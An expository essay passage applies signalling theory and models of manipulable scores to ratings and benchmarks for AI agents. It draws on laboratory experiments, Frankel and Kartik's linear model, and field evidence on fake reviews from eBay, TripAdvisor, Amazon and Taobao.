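An equal listing fee does not help in this example, because a bad agent's operator would pay any fee that a good one's would. The same problem arises when education costs both groups the same. An equal fee can separate good agents from bad ones only if good agents gain more from being listed. A biological model of begging chicks works this way: a given call has the same cost for every chick, but a hungry chick gains more from being fed. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, note that the model's prediction of a single necessary cost schedule holds only if the cost of begging does not depend on the chick's condition.

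For agents, the extra gain could come from repeat clients. If clients return only to good agents, a listing might be worth 150 to a good agent's operator and 60 to a bad one's, so a fee of 100 would keep the bad agents out. But this works only if clients can tell afterwards whether the job was done well, and every honest operator has to pay the fee.

A registry can avoid this expense by putting the cost on faking. It could ignore ratings from accounts that never paid for a job, or require a deposit that an operator loses only if a rating proves false. Either rule makes it more expensive to buy a rating while keeping an earned one nearly free.

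Lachmann and colleagues describe a natural example. Male sparrows have a black bib whose size indicates how well they fight. The bib costs almost nothing to grow, but other sparrows attack a bird whose bib exaggerates his strength. Such a penalty may also last longer than a production cost. Senders are always looking for cheaper ways to make a signal, whereas the receivers who impose a penalty have little reason to reduce it. (A marketplace that earns commission on sham jobs might be an exception.)

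Honest senders are also punished when checks go wrong. If sparrows often misread bibs, honest birds get into fights too. If an auditor wrongly penalises 2 per cent of honest agents and the penalty is 500, each honest operator expects to lose 10. More accurate checks reduce this harm to honest senders.

### A laboratory test

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested these ideas with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, half the players were senders, and a computer made half of them high-quality and half low-quality. Each sender chose one of two meaningless symbols to show a receiver. The receiver, who could not see the sender's quality, then decided whether to give the sender a resource. Senders earned 1,200 forints for getting the resource. Receivers earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality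 one. Players changed roles between rounds, and each game lasted 20 rounds.

The game had nine versions, combining three price differences between the symbols with three levels of honest cost. The two symbols could cost the same, the "strong" symbol could cost every sender 1,500 forints more, or it could cost low-quality senders 1,500 more and high-quality senders only 200 more. The honest cost was what high-quality senders paid to use the strong symbol. They paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100. In one version, high-quality senders received 100 forints for the strong symbol and 300 for the weak one, so they made money by signalling honestly, but 200 less than the weak symbol would have given them.

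| Extra price of the strong symbol | Senders' choices that matched their quality | Receivers' choices that followed the symbol | Receivers' correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| The same for all senders | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Higher for low-quality senders | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Receivers did better than chance, which was 50 per cent, only when the strong symbol was relatively more expensive for low-quality senders. The price honest high-quality senders faced made no significant difference. Senders' choices matched their quality 59 per cent of the time when honest high-quality senders were paid to use the strong symbol, 57 per cent when it was free for them, and 60 per cent when they had to pay.

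This was not a severe test of the handicap principle. The honest cost was at most 100 forints, a twelfth of the prize, so we learn little about heavy waste from the experiment. The equal price difference of 1,500 was larger than the prize, like a listing fee that nobody should pay. Számadó and colleagues did not try a moderate fee that both types could afford. The more convincing result is that signalling became fairly honest even when honest senders made money from it.

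Signalling did not become fully honest in any version. When the price difference favoured high-quality senders, about 65 per cent of them used the strong symbol in the last rounds, while more than 90 per cent of low-quality senders used the weak one. Receivers were right 58 per cent of the time, but would have been right 71 per cent of the time if they had always followed the symbols. The players may have needed more than 20 rounds to learn. But everyone took every role, which gave them a reason to build an honest convention, and operators and buyers in a real market would lack that reason.

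### Cheap signals that are partly honest

As the capped scale showed, a signal can still carry some information when its cost is too low to deter every cheater. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, study this in Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game. A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. The child can send a costly signal, and its parent then chooses whether to give it a resource. A healthy child also wants the resource but gains less from it.

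If the signal costs more than a healthy child would gain, only needy children use it. Full honesty is unstable at lower costs because healthy children start signalling when parents respond to every signal. Parents then do better to ignore signals, so children gain nothing by signalling. In the hybrid equilibrium, needy children always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and parents respond only some of the time.

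The same can happen with a badge for agents. Suppose three agents in ten are good, the badge costs any operator 12, and being hired is worth 100 to a good agent's operator and 60 to a bad one's. Buyers break even if half the agents they hire are good. In the hybrid equilibrium, all three good agents and on average three of the seven bad ones have the badge, and buyers hire an agent with a badge one time in five. A bad agent's operator then expects to gain 12 from the badge, the same as its price, and so is indifferent about buying it.

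An agent with the badge has a 50 per cent chance of being good instead of 30, and an agent without it is certainly bad. But buyers only break even, so this information doesn't make them better off. A badge that cost 60 would completely separate good agents from bad ones and leave the good agents' operators with 40 each instead of 8.

Kane and Zollman simulated evolution with both kinds of signal available. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game, each with one signal that reduced the sender's payoff enough for full honesty and one that reduced it little enough for a hybrid equilibrium. Each population started with a random mix of strategies, and strategies that did better than average spread over 50,000 generations. In the vast majority of games, the population was more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium than full honesty.

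The likely reason is that an expensive signal is hard to get started, because the first senders pay for it before many receivers respond. In the badge example, a good agent's operator profits from a badge that costs 60 only if buyers hire more than 60 per cent of the agents that have it. At a cost of 12, the threshold is 12 per cent. The advantage of a cheaper signal disappears when it is almost free. If the badge cost 0.6, buyers in the hybrid equilibrium would hire only one badge-holder in a hundred, which is hard to distinguish from a market where buyers ignore badges.

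These simulations use two types of sender, one rule for how strategies spread and no random experimentation, and random games are not a sample of real markets. Still, they suggest that a market left to itself may end up with a low-cost, partly honest score even when a fully honest one is possible. The market may also never settle, because when only the four strategies of the hybrid equilibrium are present, the population circles around that equilibrium. Faking and distrust would then rise and fall in turn.

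### When honest senders still pay

Penn and Számadó want biologists to give up the handicap principle, but they object specifically to the claim that waste makes signals honest. Their objection does not apply to Zahavi's 1977 proposal that cheating costs more than honesty, and they accept that Grafen's model supports that proposal.

Honest senders often bear a cost, and costly signalling theory helps to explain when. Honesty can be free only if the cost of a signal stays low up to the sender's true quality and then rises sharply. Growing an ornament is unlikely to produce such a cost. Penalties for lying can, but only if someone can detect the lie. A sparrow can test a rival by starting a fight, but a peahen cannot check a male's genes before she mates or punish him afterwards. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect people to use costly signals when they deal with each other only once,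 when nobody can verify the quality being signalled, or when a lie gains more than the expected penalty. A security audit from an agent that the client will never hire again could meet all three conditions.

The peacock has become a doubtful example of the handicap principle. Számadó and colleagues cite measurements which found that the train does not hinder the bird's movement. The train could still be an honest signal, because its honesty depends on how much a weak male would lose by growing a long one.

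Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, explain costly signals without treating them as handicaps. Survival and mating success multiply, so an animal does best to divide its resources between them. Suppose an animal's fitness is the amount it puts into survival times the amount it puts into signaling. An animal with 10 units does best with 5 and 5, for a fitness of 25, and one with 4 units does best with 2 and 2. The better animal has the larger signal, and neither has wasted anything. The weaker one could raise its signal to 4, but it would have nothing left for survival and its fitness would be zero.

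Spending on public test runs might indicate an agent's quality in the same way, if operators with more resources spend more on both engineering and tests. But this fails if a high score brings in money even when the agent works badly, because a weak operator can then put its whole budget into the score.

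## Differences in gaming skill and the weight buyers put on a score

In the examples so far, every operator of a bad agent found it equally hard to raise the agent's score. In practice, some operators know how to collect friendly ratings or tune an agent to a public test, while others don't know how or refuse to. Operators can also differ in access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let only a few preferred companies test model variants privately. A high score may therefore reflect either a good agent or an operator who is skilled at gaming the score.

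### Two explanations for one score

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives each sender two traits. The "natural action", *η* (eta), is what the sender would do if nobody drew conclusions from it. For an agent, this is the score it would have if buyers ignored scores, and we assume for now that it equals the agent's quality. Gaming ability, *γ* (gamma), determines how easily the sender can raise the score above *η*.

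Suppose an agent has a natural score of *η* and its operator has a gaming ability of *γ*. Raising the score to *x* costs the operator (*x* − *η*)²/(2*γ*), so the marginal cost at *x* is (*x* − *η*)/*γ* per point. Agent A has a natural score of 70 and an operator with a gaming ability of 2. For agent B, the figures are 62 and 10. If each point brings in 1, both operators raise their scores until the marginal cost reaches 1. A's operator adds 2 points and B's adds 10, so both agents end up at 72. If each point brings in 2, A ends up at 74 and B at 82.

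The single-crossing condition, which requires that the next point always cost the operator of a better agent less, fails here. At a score of 71, the next point costs A's operator 0.5 and B's 0.9, but at 75 it costs A's operator 2.5 and B's 1.3. The score cannot fully sort operators because they differ in two ways and buyers see only one number.

Buyers lose information here only because gaming ability varies. Equal inflation would do no harm, as with the ratings that were all half a star too high. Higher stakes make the loss worse because they widen the differences in gaming but not the differences in natural score. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that as the incentive to raise the score grows, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

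### The weight a market settles on

A linear version of the model shows how much information is left. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, assume that buyers estimate quality as *y* = *βx* + *β*₀. The number *β* is the weight they put on the score: if it is 0.5, they expect an agent that scores ten points higher to be five points better. An operator gains *y* and pays (*x* − *η*)²/(2*mγ*), where *m* is larger if the score is easier to game or if more money depends on it. One more point brings in *β* and costs (*x* − *η*)/(*mγ*). The operator stops where the two are equal, which gives

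*x* = *η* + *mβγ*.

Suppose that quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, with standard deviations *σ*η and *σ*γ. The variance of the scores is then *σ*η² + *m*²*β*²*σ*γ². Buyers who compare scores with the quality they later observe will find that quality rises with the score at a rate of *σ*η² divided by this variance. With *k* = *mσ*γ/*σ*η, the rate is 1/(1 + *k*²*β*²). Buyers have no reason to change their weight when it equals the rate they observe, so the market weight solves

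*β*(1 + *k*²*β*²) = 1.

The observed rate is also the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, so the weight buyers in this market put on a score equals the honest share of that variance.

The table shows the buyers' error as the average squared gap between estimated and true quality, scaled so that buyers who ignore scores have an error of 1. The last column describes buyers who subtract the average inflation but otherwise take scores at face value.

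| *k* | Market weight, and share of score variance due to quality | Error at the market weight | Error at face value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 100 |

At *k* = 2, buyers who take scores at face value do four times worse than buyers who ignore them. Buyers who discount scores correctly always do better than those who ignore them, even at *k* = 10.

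Doubling *k* from 2 to 4 lowers quality's share of the variance from 50 to about 34 per cent. This could happen if a second marketplace of the same size began to hire by the same score, because each point would then be worth twice as much. Frankel and Kartik point out in their earlier paper that showing a score to new observers can in this way make it less useful to the old ones. It could also happen if agents became more alike in quality while operators' gaming skills stayed as different as before. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the gap on Arena between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 per cent from July 2024 to September 2026. If true quality has converged that much, a given amount of uneven gaming now does about twice the damage to the ranking. (The gap is in scores, though, and gaming may have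 contributed to it at either date.)

A tester can try to lower *k* by making gaming ability more equal. One approach, train-before-test, gives every model the same preparation for a benchmark before testing it, so developers who had already prepared their models lose their advantage. It needs suitable training data, which many reasoning benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and needs no separate training set.

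Buyers may never reach the market weight. Suppose *k* is 10, and buyers start by trusting scores fully, then re-estimate their weight after each round from that round's data alone. Heavy gaming in the first round leaves quality with 1 per cent of the variance in scores, so buyers cut their weight to 0.01. Operators then have almost no reason to game, quality accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, and buyers raise their weight to 0.99. Buyers keep alternating between near-total trust and near-total distrust. These swings die out if *k* is below 2, but above 2 they persist unless buyers adjust more gradually, for example by averaging over many rounds.

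### Why a lower weight gives better estimates

The market weight is the best response to the scores that buyers see, but those scores depend on the weight. With *σ*η set to 1 and the average inflation subtracted, the buyers' squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + *k*²*β*⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real differences in quality too little weight. The second is the error from gaming. It contains *β* to the fourth power because the weight affects both how much operators game and how much of that gaming enters the buyers' estimates. Halving the weight therefore cuts gaming's effect on the estimates to a quarter and its contribution to the squared error to a sixteenth. A buyer who takes the scores as given overlooks the weight's effect on how much operators game.

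The error is smallest where 2*k*²*β*³ + *β* = 1. At *k* = 2 this gives a weight of about 0.418, compared with the market's 0.5. At the market weight, the error's two terms are 0.25 each. At 0.418, the first rises to 0.34 and the second falls to 0.12, so the error drops from 0.50 to about 0.46.

This is an improvement of only 8 per cent. The improvement is about the same at *k* = 0.625 and smaller at *k* = 10, where the error falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Operators save more, because each spends *mβ*²*γ*/2 on gaming and lowering *β* from 0.5 to 0.418 cuts this spending by 30 per cent. Frankel and Kartik leave operators' costs out of their main calculation, and note that a designer who cared about these costs would choose an even lower weight.

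Putting less weight on scores can improve buyers' estimates of quality far more when the operators of the worst agents are the best at gaming. Their gaming pushes scores closer together, so small differences in score go with large differences in quality, and buyers respond by giving scores more weight. That makes gaming more profitable and pushes scores closer still. Frankel and Kartik show that when the negative correlation between gaming skill and quality is almost perfect and *k* is just above 0.25, the market's scores end up nearly worthless, while the best fixed weight gives nearly perfect estimates. That case is extreme, but they find some negative correlation plausible among sellers who buy fake reviews, since unscrupulous sellers may also cut corners on the product. They expect a positive correlation for school tests, because money pays for both good teaching and test preparation.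 The correlation is probably negative for anonymous agents on an open registry, as with those sellers, and positive for models from well-funded laboratories, as with school tests.

### Who can hold to a lower weight

A lower weight helps only if operators believe it will last. At a weight of 0.418, quality accounts for 59 per cent of the variance in scores, so a buyer using those scores would do better with a weight of 0.59. If buyers raise the weight, operators expect it and game more, and the market returns to a weight of 0.5.

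A large platform, such as a marketplace that ranks agents in its search results, can resist by writing a low weight into its ranking formula and leaving it there. It also gets the benefit, because operators respond to its formula. Frankel and Kartik give the same advice to Google about web pages that their owners have tuned for search engines, and to Amazon about customer reviews.

Competing buyers usually can't reduce gaming by giving scores less weight. One client among thousands who does so has no effect on how much operators game, and chooses worse agents than its rivals do. Frankel and Kartik likewise expect college admissions that use test scores to become less accurate as colleges compete more. Software buyers might be a partial exception. If one company's model did the hiring for a large share of clients, its developer would in effect set the weight for all of them, and could choose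 a low one.

A marketplace also has less control over how much weight buyers put on scores if it displays the raw scores, because buyers can then ignore its search ranking and weigh the scores themselves.

### Combining several measures

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) studies an intermediary in this position. The intermediary sees several features of a sender and commits to a formula that combines them into one score, but it cannot tell the receiver how to use that score. With only one feature, the formula achieves nothing, because receivers who find that the score varies too little scale it back up. With several, the intermediary can underweight the features senders are most tempted to game and overweight others, so the score is still right on average. Receivers then have no reason to rescale the score, and they can't undo the underweighting because they don't see the separate features.

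In a hypothetical marketplace, an agent's quality is the sum of two unrelated parts, each with a variance of 1. One part is measured by client ratings, which operators can game with *k* = 2, and the other by expert audits, which nobody can game.

| What buyers see or do | Weight on ratings | Weight on audits | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They see both measures | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
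| They see only the best combined score | 0.44 | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| They are bound to follow the best formula | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Showing buyers only a score, without the separate measures behind it, achieves about three-quarters of what binding them to a decision rule would. In Ball's model generally, the receiver (here, the buyer) loses the most information to distortion when it sees every measure, less when it sees only a score, and least when it can commit to a decision rule.

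Ball's formula underweights a feature more if senders differ more in their ability to distort it. It also does so if the undistorted feature is more informative about quality, because receivers would rely heavily on such a feature, which gives senders the most reason to distort it.

Using a combined score for agents faces two obstacles. First, public registries let anyone read the individual ratings, so buyers can always recover what the combined score leaves out. Second, the receiver in Ball's model wants to know one thing, but clients want different things from an agent. A single number that mixed audits with debugging served the buyer who needed a security audit badly. A marketplace could publish one combined score for each type of job, which would keep some of the protection against gaming without mixing unrelated skills.

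### Publishing the formula

Operators cannot tailor their agents to a scoring formula they don't know. Fair Isaac, which produces the main American credit score, keeps its exact formula secret for this reason. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue that secrecy can still be a mistake.

In the model, a firm wants to hire only highly productive workers and observes two features of each worker. The causal feature raises productivity, and talented workers can improve it more easily. The correlational feature has no effect on productivity but is more common among talented workers, and anyone can fake it with almost no effort. When the firm keeps its formula secret, workers don't know what the correlational feature is, so they cannot fake it.

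Suppose a marketplace ranks agents by their reliability on realistic tasks, a causal feature, and by the quality of their documentation, a correlational one. While the formula is secret, good agents stand out partly through their documentation, so their operators can spend less on reliability. If the marketplace publishes the formula, every operator has a language model write excellent documentation, which then no longer distinguishes good agents from bad ones. Operators of good agents must invest in reliability to stand out. If reliability costs them much less than it costs operators of bad agents, only they invest, and the marketplace can tell the agents apart. If the cost difference is small, operators of bad agents invest too. The marketplace then can't tell good agents from bad ones, but it may still gain because all the agents have become more reliable.

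The firm may therefore prefer to publish the formula when the correlational feature predicts talent well, and to keep it secret when the feature predicts talent poorly. A good predictor lets talented workers neglect the causal feature, so the firm gains more by making that predictor uninformative. When publication benefits the firm, it often leaves workers worse off, because they have to make the extra investment.

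The argument holds only if some feature is worth improving. If operators can game every part of a score without improving quality, publishing the formula only shows them how to do so. Publishing it also doesn't help much if the causal feature barely affects quality and both types invest in it.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, make a case for secrecy in pay schemes. A worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the pay scheme is published, the worker concentrates on the easier task. A risk-averse worker who is unsure which task will pay more has a reason to put effort into both. A benchmark with tasks from many areas and weights published only afterwards would work similarly, although large companies that can absorb a bad result may be less sensitive to the risk.

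Hiding a benchmark's weights can also become less effective over time, because developers can learn about the weights from their scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI developers who start with a rough idea of each benchmark's hidden weights, based on its stated scope, and correct it by comparing their predicted scores with their actual ones. Gaming emerges when the weights differ from what consumers need and developers find that investing in the benchmark raises their scores faster than investing in consumers' needs. The learning speed is an assumption of the simulation, so how soon this happens in reality is uncertain. But any operator who can submit repeatedly and see the score each time can learn the same way. Hidden weights therefore protect a score better if the tester limits submissions or changes the weights from time to time.

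### Rewards by price and rewards by rank

Gans and Kominers (2026) show in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that making a score harder to game can reduce or increase gaming, depending on how the market turns scores into rewards. Where scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, making a score harder but not impossible to game increases gaming if gaming accounts for most of the variation in the score, because buyers' trust in the score then rises faster than its exposure to gaming falls.

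The linear model gives the same pattern if gaming is measured by what operators spend on it. A clean-up lowers *m*, which lowers *k*. An operator of given skill spends an amount proportional to *kβ*².

| *k* | Market weight | Relative spending on gaming | Relative number of points gained by gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

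A clean-up that lowers *k* from 10 to 2 raises spending on gaming by a quarter. Spending was lower before because buyers hardly believed the score. A further clean-up, from 2 to 0.625, returns spending to its original level. Buyers gain from both clean-ups because each makes the score more informative. If a registry removes some fake ratings and then sees more attempts to fake them, that does not mean the clean-up failed.

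Gans and Kominers find that a clean-up never backfires in this way when a fixed number of places go to the highest-scoring agents. If a marketplace's first page lists ten agents, the ten with the highest scores get those places no matter how little anyone trusts the scores. More trust therefore does not increase the reward for gaming, and average gaming falls steadily as the score becomes cleaner.

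Many markets for agents will probably combine the two. The number of places on the first page is fixed, but if buyers trust the ranking more, more of them will hire from that page, which makes each place worth more. The result for fixed places then no longer strictly applies, because the value of a place depends on trust.

Rewarding rank doesn't prevent gaming either. *CHASE* (2026) simulated 20 rounds of optimising content for its position in a ranking, in six domains including books, retail and web pages. In every domain, the features associated with a high rank became less aligned with independently judged quality. The measure of alignment, which is similar to a correlation, fell by 0.018 for books and 0.107 for web pages, but stayed positive in all six domains. Average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. The ranking therefore lost information even where the content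 did not get worse, as the linear model would predict, though most of the losses were small.

### Where the linear model may mislead

The linear model assumes that each extra point of score is worth the same to an operator. This is a reasonable approximation if buyers pay a little more for each point, but a poor one if they hire every agent above 4.5 stars and none below. With that cut-off, an operator whose agent would naturally score 4.4 has a strong reason to game the score, while an operator whose agent would score 4.9 has none. Gaming then depends on how far an agent's natural score is from the cut-off as well as on its operator's skill.

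Frankel and Kartik defend linear rules as simple and easy to compare. If the two traits follow a normal distribution or a closely related one, the market outcome they describe is also an equilibrium when buyers and operators can use any rule. Their advice to reduce the weight on the score also holds in a simple model with a maximum score, where information is lost because agents bunch at the maximum. But a designer who can commit to a rule may do better with one that isn't linear. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) finds that when falsification costs take a general form, the best rule may involve chance or even ask participants to submit falsified scores.

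Even with the best linear weight, gaming still accounts for 41 per cent of the variance in scores at *k* = 2. In *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) study rules that give participants no reason to falsify, for goods such as school places and green labels. Rules designed only to give goods to the right people typically allow falsification, which places a heavy burden on participants. Perez-Richet and Skreta identify a condition under which a falsification-proof rule is best once the planner also counts participants' welfare. A marketplace's choice depends partly on whether it cares about the money operators waste or only about the accuracy of its ranking.

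The model also treats all effort to raise the score as waste, but some of it improves the agent. A designer who wants more of that productive effort may prefer a higher weight on the score than the market gives it. Raman and colleagues model developers who invest in capabilities such as mathematics or coding, differ in how well they turn investment into capability, and respond to the weight an evaluator gives each capability. In data from Arena, they found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged. Each additional ten points of gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. This fits the idea that leaderboards direct real work to weak spots, but Arena's votes measure both the gap and the improvement, so developers who had only learned to please voters in those categories would produce the same pattern. Raman and colleagues also caution that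 their data do not show that evaluation caused the gaps to narrow.

Finally, buyers may want the skill that the model calls gaming ability. An operator who can quickly tune an agent to a public test may be equally quick to tune it to a client's own tests, and a client with a good set of tests would pay for that. Frankel and Kartik cover this case by letting the buyer care about a mixture, with a share *κ* (kappa) on gaming ability and the rest on the natural score. If the traits are uncorrelated, the advice to use a lower weight than the market's reverses once *κ* exceeds

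1 − (√(1 + 4*m*) − 1)/(2*m*).

The threshold is about 0.38 when *m* = 1 and 0.5 when *m* = 2. Above the threshold, the buyer should commit to a higher weight than the market's, because stronger incentives make the score a better measure of gaming ability. Skill at tuning an agent to a test could be useful enough to some clients to pass the threshold, but skill at buying ratings is useless to all of them. A marketplace would therefore need to know which kind of gaming its scores attract before choosing a weight.

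## Customer ratings in human online markets

The kind and amount of gaming a score attracts depend on facts that can't be derived from a theoretical model. The best measurements come from eBay, Amazon, travel sites, the Chinese marketplace Taobao and freelancing platforms, where people rate other people or products.

### What a good record is worth on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues ran the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system, reported in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006). One of them, John Swanson, sold old postcards on eBay under an identity with more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He created seven new identities without ratings and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he sold under the old identity and which under a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same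 starting price and information. One dealer packed every parcel, so the goods and the service did not differ.

The established identity sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new identities sold 56 per cent. Allowing for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay the established identity about 8.1 per cent more, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from just below zero to about 18 per cent. Some of the premium may also come from buyers' own earlier dealings with the seller, because past customers made up 24 per cent of the bidding on the established identity's lots and 11 per cent on the new identities' lots.

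In the terms of Spence's model, the experiment measures *B*, what a seller gains from a good score. It cannot show whether good scores deserve the premium, since the same dealer stood behind all of them. For that, Resnick and colleagues turn to eBay's transactions on one day in February 1999. Among sellers with five to 20 positive ratings and no bad or neutral one, 0.71 per cent of sales led to a complaint. Among those with exactly one bad or neutral rating, 2.5 per cent did. So a single early complaint went with more than three times the risk of another. (The outcome here is itself a rating, and buyers at the time had reason to hold complaints back.)

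Buyers seem to have overlooked negative ratings. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new seller identities one or two negative ratings and offered 35 more pairs of lots. Identities with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16. Neither sales nor prices differed significantly. The sample was small, but the most likely reason is that eBay showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click to see more.

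The new seller identities each collected up to 17 positive ratings during the first experiment, but these had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay. *Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) found that newcomers to a large freelancing platform bid low wages at first and raise them once they have experience and public reviews.

### Hotels with more to gain from faking

Faking is hard to measure because a good fake review looks like a real one. To address this, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same 2,931 American hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through the site in the previous six months. If hotels fake reviews, their reviews should differ between the sites, and the difference should be largest for the hotels with the strongest reason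 to cheat.

Mayzlin and colleagues expected a hotel's incentive to fake reviews to depend on who owns it. A fake review helps one hotel, but exposure can hurt every hotel in the group, so an owner with 41 hotels risks more with each fake than an owner with one. For example, when TripAdvisor learned that an executive of an Irish hotel had solicited positive reviews, it put a warning on that hotel's page and also removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

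As expected, an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, after accounting for the difference between them on Expedia. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 37 of them with five stars. Rivals were also targets, since a hotel within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more one- and two-star reviews than an isolated hotel.

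TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain some of the extra praise for those hotels on TripAdvisor. It doesn't explain the negative reviews of neighboring hotels well, since guests would have to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, which they can rarely know. The estimates compare kinds of hotel, so they leave out any fake reviewing that all kinds do equally.

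Ownership here is much like gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's model, because it affects how much a hotel inflates its score and travellers cannot see it. Average scores would not have revealed the inflation either. Hotels averaged 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, even though scores were easier to inflate on TripAdvisor.

### Refunded five-star reviews on Amazon

Expedia's rule makes a fake review more expensive, but a seller can still pay for one. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined and observed Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the price back through PayPal. Amazon labels the review a verified purchase. Sellers offered an extra payment, averaging $6.24, for about 15 per cent of the products.

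For a seller who pays no such extra, the number of additional sales that one fake review must bring in to pay for itself is

*Q* = (1 − *λ* + *τ* + *f* + *c*) / (*λ* − *c*).

Here *λ* is the profit margin before fees, *τ* the sales tax, *f* PayPal's fee and *c* Amazon's commission, all as shares of the price. He et al. put the tax at 6.56 per cent, PayPal's fee at 2.9 per cent and the commission in many categories at 8 per cent. They compare two products with the same price, one of which costs less to make because it is of lower quality.

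| | Worse product | Better product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $25 | $25 |
| Cost to make | $15 | $20 |
| Full cost of one fake review | about $19.40 | about $24.40 |
| Profit on one extra sale | $8 | $3 |
| Extra sales needed | 2.4 | 8.1 |

Spence's condition runs backwards here. The fake review costs the seller of the worse product less, and each extra sale earns that seller more.

A reasonable counterargument comes from the economics of advertising. Customers who try a good product buy it again and recommend it, so its seller should be willing to spend more to attract them. If this effect were the stronger one, most fake reviews would be for good products and would do buyers little harm.

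He and colleagues therefore followed about 1,500 products while their sellers were buying reviews and after they stopped. During the buying, the number of new reviews a week roughly doubled, the average new rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5, and sales went up. Afterwards, ratings and sales fell, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 per cent. It rose most for newly listed products, which counts against the idea that good newcomers use fake reviews to get started. Some customers may have left one star to punish the misleading rating rather than to judge the product, but the rating had misled them in either case.

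Sellers often cut prices and advertise during fake-review campaigns, so a rise in sales alone doesn't show that the reviews worked. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions missed most of the boost, and comparison with these products showed that the fake reviews raised sales.

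Buyers could not have identified these products by a low rating, because they averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them. That was slightly higher than the average for competing products, perhaps because of earlier campaigns. Amazon eventually deleted about half of their reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, whereas half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. The sample leaves out sellers who recruit through less visible channels. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for a Canadian campaign group, describes a continuing trade in which brokers keep adapting to the platforms' detection methods.

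### Paying for reviews of any kind

On Taobao, paying for reviews had the opposite effect. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, a merchant could promise a rebate averaging about 20 cents to every customer who wrote a detailed review, whether favourable or not. The merchant could not choose whom to reward, and shoppers saw the promise before they bought.

Suppose a good review raises a seller's later profit by 1 and a bad review lowers it by 3. A seller who satisfies 95 customers in 100 then gains 0.80 from the average review, while one who satisfies 70 in 100 loses 0.20. If sellers can promise customers a rebate of 0.20 for each review, the first seller still gains 0.60 per review and the second loses 0.40, so only the first makes the promise. The rebate is the same for both, like an equal listing fee, but it separates them because reviews are worth more to the better seller. Any rebate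 below 0.80 would do this, since the worse seller loses from the average review even without paying a rebate.

Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016), in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, found that better sellers on Taobao offered buyers a rebate for leaving a review, and that items with the rebate had sales nearly 30 per cent higher. The offer should help good new sellers most, because shoppers can learn something from it before anyone has written a review. However, sellers chose whether to offer the rebate, so some of the 30 per cent may come from other things that better sellers do well. The rebate is also a small discount, which could itself have raised sales.

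In theory, such rebates may not separate good sellers from bad ones. Li (2010) modeled them and found a pooling equilibrium in which both types of seller offer them, presumably because a seller who refused would look worse. Buyers still gain, because they can learn from the reviews which sellers are good.

A seller's own description can be believable for similar reasons. In *Seller Reputation and Trust in Pre-Trade Communication* (Jullien and Park, 2011), a seller receives a good or a bad item each period and announces which it is, and the buyer later reports whether the announcement was true. If nine in ten of an able seller's items are good, telling the truth means accepting a low price on one sale in ten, while a seller with five good items in ten would have to accept it on five. In one equilibrium, able sellers therefore always tell the truth, and the others sometimes lie and damage their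 records. In another, buyers ignore what sellers announce. Public feedback on whether an agent matched its description would likewise give operators of good agents a reason to describe them accurately.

### Inflation without fraud

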